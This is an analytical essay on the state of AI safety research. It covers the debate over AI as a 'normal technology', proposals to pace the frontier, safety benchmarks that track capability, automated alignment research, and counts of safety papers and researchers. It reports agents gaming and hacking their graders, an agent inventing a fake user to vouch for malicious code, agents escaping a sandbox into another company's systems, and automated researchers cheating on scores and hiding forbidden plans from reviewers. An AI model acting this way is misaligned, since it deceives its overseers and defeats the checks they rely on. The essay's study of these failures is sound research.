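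Narayanan and Kapoor begin by distinguishing three stages: inventing a method, making products that use it, and people adopting those products. In Narayanan's slides on the essay, the language model is the invention, an AI code editor is a product built on it, and adoption is people starting to use the editor to make simple apps. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. A hospital can't adopt a diagnostic program the day the program passes an exam, because someone has to fit it into the hospital's routines, satisfy regulators and work out who is liable for its errors. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades.

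On control, they think what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, which people gain by using tools. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. As AI improves, they expect more and more of people's work to consist of supervising it, using methods such as auditing, monitoring and fail-safes. These methods lie between trusting a model's own judgement and having a person approve every action.

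A person with a powerful AI can do at least as much as the AI alone, but this comparison is less informative when the person contributes little. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an online discussion, readers considered a future in which chief executives defer to AI even on high-level strategy. Those executives would still formally be in charge, but their actual control would depend on whether they could recognise bad advice.

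Narayanan and Kapoor expect little from alignment as a defence against misuse, because legitimate and malicious users can make the same request. A hospital's technicians might ask a model for a script that scans the hospital's network for weaknesses, and a gang planning to extort money from the hospital might ask in exactly the same words. The model can't refuse the gang without also refusing the technicians, and giving it enough private information to tell them apart would create new security risks. The main defences therefore have to be further downstream, in this case on the hospital's network.

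They therefore prefer to aim for resilience, which means society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. The essay's proposals include protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and policy skills that defence requires, and taking steps that would help however AI develops. The essay also supports funding research into downstream risks, so it isn't a claim that present safety research is sufficient.

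Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their forecast offers limited reassurance, because they describe what they regard as the median outcome and don't put probabilities on the others. Christiano's September estimate, a 15% chance of takeover within three years, is compatible with a median future in which AI is perfectly normal. Someone can accept their forecast as the most likely one and still think the world is running an intolerable risk.

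### What resilience can do

The slow spread of AI doesn't protect against criminals, who don't need a procurement department's approval to use it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), their reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of jobs but not their view of safety. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

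They are sceptical of trying to keep dangerous AI out of circulation. Nuclear non-proliferation works as well as it does because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. If restrictions delay the spread of dangerous AI by a few months, they argue, it is urgent to strengthen defences in that time.

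Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is computer security. For years, free tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of inputs until something breaks, have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and gained more. In biology, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would work whether or not the attacker had used AI.

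They concede that early internet attacks completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, when 15-year-olds could take down major websites. They also concede that AI might do the same, that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the American government has done little to build the resilience they recommend. Their plan is good, but it is no reason for calm until someone carries it out properly.

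Resilience also works best against harms that a society can survive and repair. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but a sufficiently lethal engineered pandemic might be much harder to recover from. Critics therefore want to stop some capabilities from spreading at all, even if that only delays their spread.

### When AI does the research

A system that usually succeeds may still be too unreliable to use. If an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time, and one error spoils the result, it finishes correctly only about 35% of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote a February 2026 paper on this problem. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), the paper proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

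This supports slow adoption where failures do serious harm and are hard to spot. The support is much weaker in mathematics, where a proof checker can reject a thousand bad proofs and keep the good one, and in hacking, where an attacker may need to get in only once. AI research is somewhat similar, because a lab can run many experiments and keep what works.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the progress in AI agents. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the company for withholding the code and the instructions, but accepted the project as part of the "mounting evidence" that agents can work for very long periods with little or no human help.

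The 2025 essay rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios and the need to look beyond its own picture of the future. Narayanan (2026) made the most important qualification in July, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He argued that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it, and he maintains that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

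Narayanan is probably right that jobs wouldn't vanish overnight, but a dangerous system might do harm without leaving the lab. The speed limits in his theory come mostly from customers, regulators and the habits of large organisations, and a lab that uses its own model for research faces few of them. He observed in the same talk that AI researchers and software engineers had been the first to need to adapt.

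The labs also mean to reduce human control over that work. Piper (2026) writes in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that both OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand as much research and development as possible to AI, until people mostly read the results of experiments that AI systems have run. This plan conflicts directly with a theory in which more and more human work consists of controlling AI.

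*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes six of the essay's claims, including the claim that control is enough without alignment. This is perhaps the central disagreement. Monitoring and fail-safes work well against a machine that malfunctions, because it isn't trying to evade them. But the agent that invented a second user to vouch for its malicious code was trying to fool the person checking it. Controls can be built against deception too, but they get harder to build as the AI gets better at deceiving.

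How close AI is to improving itself remains uncertain. In a report for Anthropic, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, removed the most useful evidence from the public version and was about to sell shares, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

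Those are good reasons to want the evidence published. But the estimate is less dramatic than talk of an intelligence explosion. If both figures are right, AI added about four-fifths of a year's progress to that year. An explosion would require the gains to keep growing, and one year's figure can't establish that they will. It does show why Narayanan's argument now depends heavily on the words "unless and until".

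### A broader definition of safety

Some researchers think the field looks neglected because people define it too narrowly. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) objects to treating AI safety as the study of existential risk. It argues that this framing may exclude people who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn those who doubt the extinction forecasts against safety measures in general.

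Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh carried out a systematic review of the field. Such reviews set rules for searching and selecting papers so that reviewers can't just pick their favourites. They drew mainly on peer-reviewed research and found a wide range of practical work on the faults of existing systems. Much of it concerns adversarial robustness, which means keeping a model accurate when someone tampers with its input, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh regard this work as a continuation of the safety engineering that other industries have long practised.

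The review is good evidence that safety research is varied, but it can't show that there is enough of it, because it doesn't compare the amount of research with the size of the risk. It also isn't a neutral sample of the field, because it is based mainly on journals and conferences and will miss many of the ideas that alignment researchers publish as preprints or blog posts.

Critics would also ask how much of this work helps against the dangers they fear. A method that stops a car from misreading a stop sign with a sticker on it makes the car safer, but it may not help stop an agent from hiding its mistakes from its users. The total could therefore be large even if there is too little of the research that matters most. Interpretability is more promising, since the same tools might help a hospital check a diagnosis and a lab catch a model lying.

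Still, the sandbox failures of 2026 support the broader definition. If LeCun is right about the cause, ordinary computer security might have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face, and a count of only superintelligence papers would leave out security research. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher, who is far more worried than LeCun, also named weak cybersecurity as one of the main ways AI might do great harm.

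In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, Kasirzadeh (2026) calls AI a transformative chapter in the history of mathematics, though not the last one. The year's progress also makes practical safety harder to separate from existential risk. In 2015, an agent escaping its sandbox and breaking into another company's computers was speculation. By late 2026 it was a practical fault in an existing system, one that even a researcher who studies only present-day problems would have to study.

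## The case that the amount of safety research is the wrong thing to ask about

Some people who take AI risk very seriously doubt that doubling the amount of safety research would help much. Some believe that no number of researchers could finish in time at the present pace. Others suspect that much of what is called safety research mainly makes AI more capable, so more of it could do harm. Many people at the leading labs expect AI systems to do most of the research before long, which would make the number of human researchers a poor guide to how much gets done.

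### Time to do the research

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can make superintelligence safe with anything like current methods, and that the world should stop trying to build it. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than designing each part, and they understand little of the result. They can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to overthrow humanity, and must then trust those methods the first time a system could overthrow it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't fetch back for repairs. Probes have failed even though their builders understood the physics very well.

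Hiring more researchers wouldn't remove this difficulty, because they would have only the same weak systems to practise on. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants more time for safety work, though not nearly as much. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he criticised people who had demanded extreme action on AI without the evidence to justify it. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

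Two things had persuaded Amodei. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He said the agents behaved like a fanatical collective, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

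Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people very effectively. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave, and he believes an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

This is a better version of Andrew Ng's complaint that safety research had started too early, but it has the same weakness. Amodei's own work on AI's risks in 2016 described systems that game their rewards, as the Hugging Face agents later tried to do. Research on weak systems identified the problem a decade early, though it didn't produce a reliable solution.

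Amodei thinks people can learn most of what they need from current models and ones coming soon. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those lessons to fail on the first system that can overpower its makers. If they are right, an extra year or two would make researchers more confident but not much safer.

They also disagree about what to do while nobody knows who is right. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He would continue more slowly, and said that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Yudkowsky and Soares would stop until someone shows that it can be done.

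Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This assumes that whoever builds it will control it. If builders in any country would lose control of it, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, nobody gains by being first, and even a selfish government has reason to sign a treaty, provided that it and its rivals believe the argument.

Amodei writes of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that careful engineering deals with most of the problems of today's systems, but doubts that it will be enough for later ones. Amodei's plan depends heavily on its being enough, because if careful engineering can't make superintelligence safe, a slower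 pace only delays the disaster.

### How much time a slowdown would buy

Amodei's plan includes a legal waiting period. A company that trained a significantly more capable model couldn't use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version on its own.

A 60-day wait for a new model delays a lab's progress by less than 60 days, because the lab keeps working with its older model. If the older model doubles the speed of research compared with working without AI, and the new one would triple it, then during the wait the lab does as much research as it would in 120 days without AI, instead of 180. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 60 days' worth in 20 days, so the wait delays it by 20 days.

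The delays add up over successive models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would gain only two or three days.

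Lifland stresses that the waiting-period figures are highly uncertain. If they are roughly right, the waiting period would gain less than half of the single extra year Amodei hopes for. Amodei also proposes other measures, including letting the government block dangerous training, and he would let a regulator make the wait much longer.

Lifland thinks even two years would be far too short. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and America's lead over China is nowhere near that long. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing.

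The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He had earlier described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but changed that to 85 after seeing the 14-day figure. He thinks the driver needs to stop. Slowing down does help a driver who can see a little way ahead, because a slower car can stop in a shorter distance. Amodei believes that research on current models gives people that much warning, while Häggström's analogy assumes they have none.

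### Safety tests that measure capability

Extra time is useful only if people spend it on work that makes AI safer, and it's hard to tell which work does. In their safetywashing study, Ren and colleagues compared chat models' capability ranking with their rankings on many safety tests besides the two human-preference tests described earlier. They scored every test so that a higher score meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

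| What a high score means | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises right and wrong in everyday cases | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Copes with questions written to fool older models | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Doesn't repeat common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answers graduate-level science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treats groups alike in decisions such as organ transplants | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
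| Is as accurate as it is confident | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Refuses harmful requests wrapped in known tricks | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Behaves decently in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Doesn't just agree with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of America's two main college admission tests correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. They concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with general capability.

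The results aren't easy to guess from the names of the tests. More capable models were better at recognising right and wrong, but they also tended to flatter the user more. GPQA is in the table because researchers use it to study how people can supervise AI with more knowledge than they have, but it ranks models much as an ordinary exam would. The weapons result is the least surprising, since more knowledge lowers a model's score on that test.

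Even two ways of scoring the same property can lead to opposite conclusions. A model is well calibrated if it's right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, 60% of the time when it is 60% confident, and so on. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. A second model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gets a much better score because it answers more questions correctly. In the study, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while RMS calibration error, which doesn't reward a model for getting more answers right, correlated at only 20.1%.

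A company that reports the Brier score can therefore announce better calibration whenever it trains a stronger model. Ren and colleagues think that companies present results this way partly for public relations, and researchers partly to win grants. They also describe papers that people accept as safety work because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote them. These practices could inflate counts of safety research.

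A high correlation can also mean that a problem needs less research. If models become more truthful as they grow, companies will fix much of the problem anyway by building larger models. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on faults that persist or get worse as models grow. Sycophancy was one such fault in their data. By this reasoning, moving a hundred researchers from truthfulness to sycophancy could do more good than hiring a hundred more to study truthfulness.

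The study doesn't show that safety research speeds up capabilities, because it compares different models. Even if cleverer models tend to be more truthful, a method might make a particular model more truthful without making it cleverer. Researchers would have to test the same model before and after applying the method. Ren and colleagues know this, but they doubt that researchers will keep doing so once a test becomes popular and they are under pressure to raise the score by any means.

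The figures are also dated, since they come from models of early 2024 and before, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. Whether a test measures something separate from general ability can change as models improve. ANLI may once have done so, because it was built from questions that the best models of the time got wrong.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) later made the before-and-after comparison in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, training models to reduce ten faults, including sycophancy. They rejected any training method that significantly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Sycophancy fell without a switch to a bigger model, so deliberate work can improve a trait that greater capability seemed to make worse. But they checked only for losses in capability. A method that made the model much more capable would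 have passed, so the experiment can't show how often safety work also advances capabilities.

### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the example safety researchers argue about most. Ren and colleagues collect arguments on both sides but don't trust any of them to replace measurement.

A powerful system that takes requests literally could do terrible harm, as King Midas found when he got exactly what he asked for. When people judge a system's actual answers, they convey a good deal that their instructions leave out. A model may also remain competent in an unfamiliar situation while pursuing the wrong goal, so it's worth training the goal even if the training looks much like training for skill.

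The main argument against training models on people's preferences is that people prefer clever answers, so this partly trains a model to be clever. Most of the preferences companies collect are about commercial tasks such as completing code and editing copy. People also want things that are bad for them, as addictive video feeds show.

The measurements partly support each side. Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots. Some of the best base models beat many of the chat models on MT-Bench, the conversation test, so much of what that test measures evidently comes from the original training. Chat models were worse calibrated than base models, with an error 11.5% larger on average, which suggests that chat training makes models less safe in this respect. Sycophancy rose with capability almost as strongly among base models as among chat models,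 so human feedback, which people often blame for sycophancy, can hardly be the whole explanation.

None of this settles whether the technique sped up the race to build powerful AI, which depends mostly on what companies would have done without it. They had an obvious commercial reason to make their models follow instructions, so they might well have developed something similar within a year or two. In that case, the safety researchers who worked on it did little to speed up AI, but they also deserve little credit for the safety it brought, since that would have arrived soon anyway.

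The same question arises about whole companies. Amodei says that Anthropic tries to be a leading company partly so that others will copy its safety practices, and he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that others then copy the racing too, which isn't worth it if the safety practices they copy are inadequate. Much of the most useful safety research can't be done until someone has built a very capable model to study.

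### Letting AI do the research

frmsaul (2026) writes in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the labs' main alignment strategy is to have AI speed up safety research. If this works, the amount of safety research will depend less on how many people do it than on how much computing power the labs give it.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues is some of the best evidence that it can work. For each of the ten faults, which also included deception and giving in to harmful requests, they ran five Claude Opus 4.8 agents in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent wrote up a proposed training method before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip and received a score based on three to five safety tests. The agents could read one another's results before trying again.

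The scoring made it hard to succeed by luck or by narrow tricks. A method had to improve the model on every test, or it scored zero overall. The researchers also hid one test from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on this test for all ten faults. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, for ideas on seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

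This comparison wasn't fair, as Chen and colleagues say. The researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, whereas the agents' best result was the highest of about 150 scored attempts. It may be fairer to compare the 30 runs that began from a human idea with the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no noticeable difference. For problems like these, experienced researchers seem to add little by telling the agents where to start.

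A further trial was closer to the labs' idea of using today's AI to align its successor. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The agent used only about 2,400 training examples, and the resulting model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the score covers just the ten faults, so the agent may have done much worse on alignment as a whole.

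### Problems without a score

All of this relied on tests that the agents could use to check whether they were succeeding. When Chen and colleagues let agents work towards a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. The agents needed several different tests of the same fault. Nobody has even one good test for some of the most worrying faults, such as a model behaving well until it has a real chance to seize power.

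Some of the agents also cheated. Chen and colleagues caught 39 attempts among 1,601 methods. In most, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it copied the format of the tests into its training data or hid from the reviewer that its plan was forbidden. None of the cheating affected the reported results, but these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. A more determined one might tamper with the scoring itself.

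Research could go badly wrong even if every agent were honest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes a failure that people know about from one that they mistake for success. If humans and AI together find no way to align the next model, the lab at least knows not to go ahead. The paper's greater concern is research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Suppose an AI researcher reports that it has searched a new model for signs of deception and found none. The report would look the same whether the model was honest or the search had missed the relevant signs. A thousand similar reports would add little reassurance if the systems that wrote them shared a blind spot.

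The usual remedy is good judgement about which research to trust and pursue, but AI systems have so far shown little of it in safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers rate proposals for safety projects, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs in which the researchers felt strongly that one proposal was better. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with these verdicts 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would do at least as well as Fable 5 about one time in 25, so even that small advantage is uncertain.

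A model could disagree with human researchers and still be right, because TASTE measures agreement and doesn't track which projects succeed. Evidence from AI research more generally makes this less likely. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, and compared them with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals covered the same tasks and methods as the papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI found the AI ones least competitive in their chances of success, and gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared. However, the experts were also predicting success without having observed it.

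frmsaul proposes a division of labour in which AI takes the tasks with a number to improve, and people decide which numbers matter and work on the questions that don't have one. One such question is whether a safety method will still work on a smarter model. Choosing the number is a serious responsibility, as the safetywashing results show. An agent told to improve TruthfulQA, for instance, might do it by making the model better informed in general. Thousands of hours of automated "safety research" could then go mostly into capabilities.

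The labs will also automate capabilities research, where results are easier to measure. Companies already sell tasks for training AI to improve AI. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train, but some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and testing a fix for those would take far longer. They fear that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability. If so, automation could leave safety research further behind even while producing far more of it, unless someone holds capabilities back. Lifland allows for help from AI in his forecast and still expects the work to take many years.

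## How many papers, people and dollars go into safety research

The numbers of AI safety papers, researchers and grants that people have counted have all grown fast from very little. But two counts of papers from the same six years differ by a factor of nearly 100, partly because one covers far more publications and partly because they use different definitions of "safety".

### Papers at the main conferences

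The narrower count covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three most prestigious machine-learning conferences. In 2026 its compilers used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers these conferences had accepted since 2019 into four classes, based on their titles and abstracts. The safety class covers misaligned AI and the risks of the most capable models. The second covers truthfulness, reliability and explainability, the third covers ethics and fairness, and the last, general capabilities, covers the rest of the field.

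The model classified 2,328 papers as safety papers, or 4.2% of the total. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701 papers) to 1.5% in 2023, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979). The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet met.

A language model will misclassify some papers, but a steady error rate can't explain this rise. Even if all nine of the safety papers it found in 2019 were actually ordinary papers, it misclassified only one paper in 300. At that rate, it would have wrongly counted about 40 papers as safety research in 2026.

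A change in how researchers describe their work is harder to rule out. Researchers might have presented a method for making chatbots follow instructions as a way to build a better chatbot in 2019, and as a contribution to alignment in 2026. A classifier that reads only titles and abstracts would count only the 2026 version. Some of the growth could be relabelling, though probably not most of a 25-fold increase.

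Nearly half of the safety papers are about interpretability (657) or training models to be aligned (457). Much of the work that also makes a better product is probably in the second group. Only 34 papers are mainly about models that scheme or deceive, and only nine are about AI control, preventing a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. These two figures understate the work, because the model that classified the papers gave each one a single subject, so a paper on catching lies by reading a model's internal activity might count as interpretability. The count also leaves out preprints and blog posts, where safety researchers publish a good deal of their work.

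Most of the growth has come from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. The compilers checked the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements against a list of organisations and funders active in the field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text the compilers could retrieve had one, or about 16%. They think they missed around a tenth of such links, too few to change the share much.

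Safety has evidently become a normal subject for researchers with no visible tie to the safety movement. This should encourage Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who want a broad field, but someone worried mainly about extinction has less reason to be pleased, since these researchers may have chosen their subjects for different reasons. The compilers tried using language models to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that the models did this poorly.

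### Why another count finds 2%

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts safety research much more broadly. Its *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that researchers published about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. An update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Annual output roughly quadrupled over those years, but the share was still about 2% because the rest of AI research was growing too.

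The newest data run from 2019 to 2024. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly a tenth of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles altogether. Safety's share is therefore a little under 3%. Because both percentages are rounded, this estimate is too rough to show whether the share has risen above 2%.

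| Years | ETO's safety articles | Share of AI research | Safety papers at the three conferences | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 2% | 114 (from 2019) | 0.7% |
| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 2% | 215 (from 2019) | 0.9% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | just under 3% | 585 | 1.9% |
| 2026 | no data yet | no data yet | 999 (two conferences) | 8.3% |

The 8.3% figure for the top conferences covers a single recent year, while the 2% figure is an average over six earlier years, so the gap doesn't show that the conferences take safety four times as seriously as the rest of the field. In the years that both counts cover, the conferences' share is the lower of the two. An average also understates the latest share when a subject is growing this fast. The conferences averaged 1.9% over 2019 to 2024, although their share in 2024 alone was 4.2%.

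The counts also use different definitions of safety. ETO used what it calls "a very broad definition" and trained a machine-learning model to find articles that fit. It found articles on gender bias, algorithmic fairness and data poisoning, which means sabotaging a model by tampering with its training data. ETO could therefore count an article on whether a bank's software treats women fairly as safety research, while the conference count has a separate class for ethics and fairness. ETO's list of the ten companies that publish most on safety includes Robert Bosch, ahead of the AI chipmaker Nvidia. Bosch is a German maker of car parts, and its articles may well make cars safer but probably have little to do with superintelligence.

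A broad search of a huge database also picks up more mistakes, and ETO warns that its model sometimes produces false positives. If the model wrongly accepted one in a hundred of the other AI articles, it would add nearly 20,000 articles, which is more than a third of the apparent total. The actual error rate could be much lower, but even a small rate can greatly inflate the count because safety articles are rare.

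Safety's share also depends heavily on which articles it is measured against. ETO's total for AI research includes work such as programs that find tumours in X-rays, which does little to bring superintelligence closer. Dropping all the medical articles would raise safety's share only slightly, to about 3.1%, but medicine is just one of many applied fields. At the other extreme, ETO counts more than 130,000 articles on large language models. Dividing the 56,000 safety articles by that number gives 43%, but this isn't a meaningful share, since many of the safety articles have nothing to do with language models.

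The conference count is the better guide to how safety research compares with capabilities research today, because it is recent and covers the researchers who develop the main methods. In 2024, when Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors asked for a third of research budgets to go to safety, they used an estimate of 1% to 3%. That range fits ETO's figures but is now too low for the top conferences. But 8.3% is a generous estimate of the share of work aimed at preventing a catastrophe, because much of the work counted could serve other purposes. Neither count includes the frontier labs' unpublished research.

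### People

In the best-known headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025. About 600 were doing technical research, and 500 were working on policy, governance and advocacy. For 2022, McAleese had estimated 300 in technical research and 100 in the other areas.

McAleese listed about 70 technical organisations and 45 to 50 others, and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. McAleese consulted each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he called "an intuitive guess". Overestimates and underestimates may partly cancel out in the total, but leaving out organisations can only make it too low.

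Readers who knew particular organisations found both undercounts and overcounts. Someone at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical safety staff, while McAleese listed 10. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people McAleese counted there worked on governing very powerful AI. Several readers thought the figures for the frontier labs were too low.

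The more serious objection is that McAleese counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. The count may miss a professor who spends most of the week on alignment but runs an ordinary computer-science group. Readers also said that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese agreed that the total leaves out people who divide their time between safety and other work.

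The conference papers suggest that these omissions are large. If only about 16% of the safety papers accepted in 2026 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, a list of such organisations will miss most of the people writing them. Many of those people may write one safety paper a year among several on other subjects, so they would add fewer FTEs than their headcount suggests, but there are a lot of them.

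McAleese's estimate of the number of technical researchers in 2016 rose from fewer than 50 in the 2022 version to more than 100 in the 2025 version. If each update adds people who had already been working on safety for years, today's total is presumably missing such people too. Based on these revisions, one reader suggested that McAleese was undercounting by 50% to 100%, which would put the true number of technical researchers today at 900 to 1,200.

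That correction is probably too large. McAleese explained that the newer version uses each organisation's present size for every year since it was founded, so it lists 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company began. This inflates the figures for earlier years but doesn't affect the 2025 figure. Some of the revision therefore came from this method, and only the rest is evidence that people are still missing from the count.

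McAleese's two totals may also exaggerate recent growth, because the second includes more organisations. The rise from 400 to 1,100 in three years is equivalent to 40% a year. A curve fitted to the technical organisations alone gives 21% a year, which is probably too low because the figures it uses for earlier years are inflated.

By 2026 many more people were training for the field. Research fellowships in AI safety, which typically pair a newcomer with an experienced researcher for a few months, were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year. If only a fifth of them found full-time technical safety jobs, they would add 400 to 500 researchers to the 600 McAleese counted the year before. MATS, one of the most prestigious fellowships, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, though less selective programmes probably do worse.

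Safety research is now mostly short of experienced people. Junior researchers need someone to supervise them, and organisations with too few senior staff mainly hire people who can already work alone. Doubling the number of fellows therefore won't double useful research unless more people can lead it.

### How many people work on capabilities

A comparable count of capabilities researchers would require deciding whom to include. Someone who invents a better training algorithm obviously belongs, but it's less clear whether to include an engineer who makes chips run a little faster or a programmer who builds an app on top of someone else's model.

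If each of the 12,000 conference papers accepted in 2026 had five authors, and each author appeared on two papers, then about 30,000 people wrote them, or fifty for every technical safety researcher in McAleese's count. This estimate is crude because McAleese counted full-time work, while the 30,000 are authors, including some students who publish one paper and leave and some people who work on safety. The ratio could easily be half as large, or twice as large if it included engineers who never publish.

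One reader of McAleese's post guessed from the growth of papers and companies that capabilities research was growing by 30% to 40% a year. At 35% it would grow about 4.5-fold in five years, while a safety field growing by 21% a year would grow 2.6-fold. But safety's share of the conference papers has risen every year since 2021. Both could be true if specialist safety organisations are growing slowly while researchers elsewhere take up the subject quickly.

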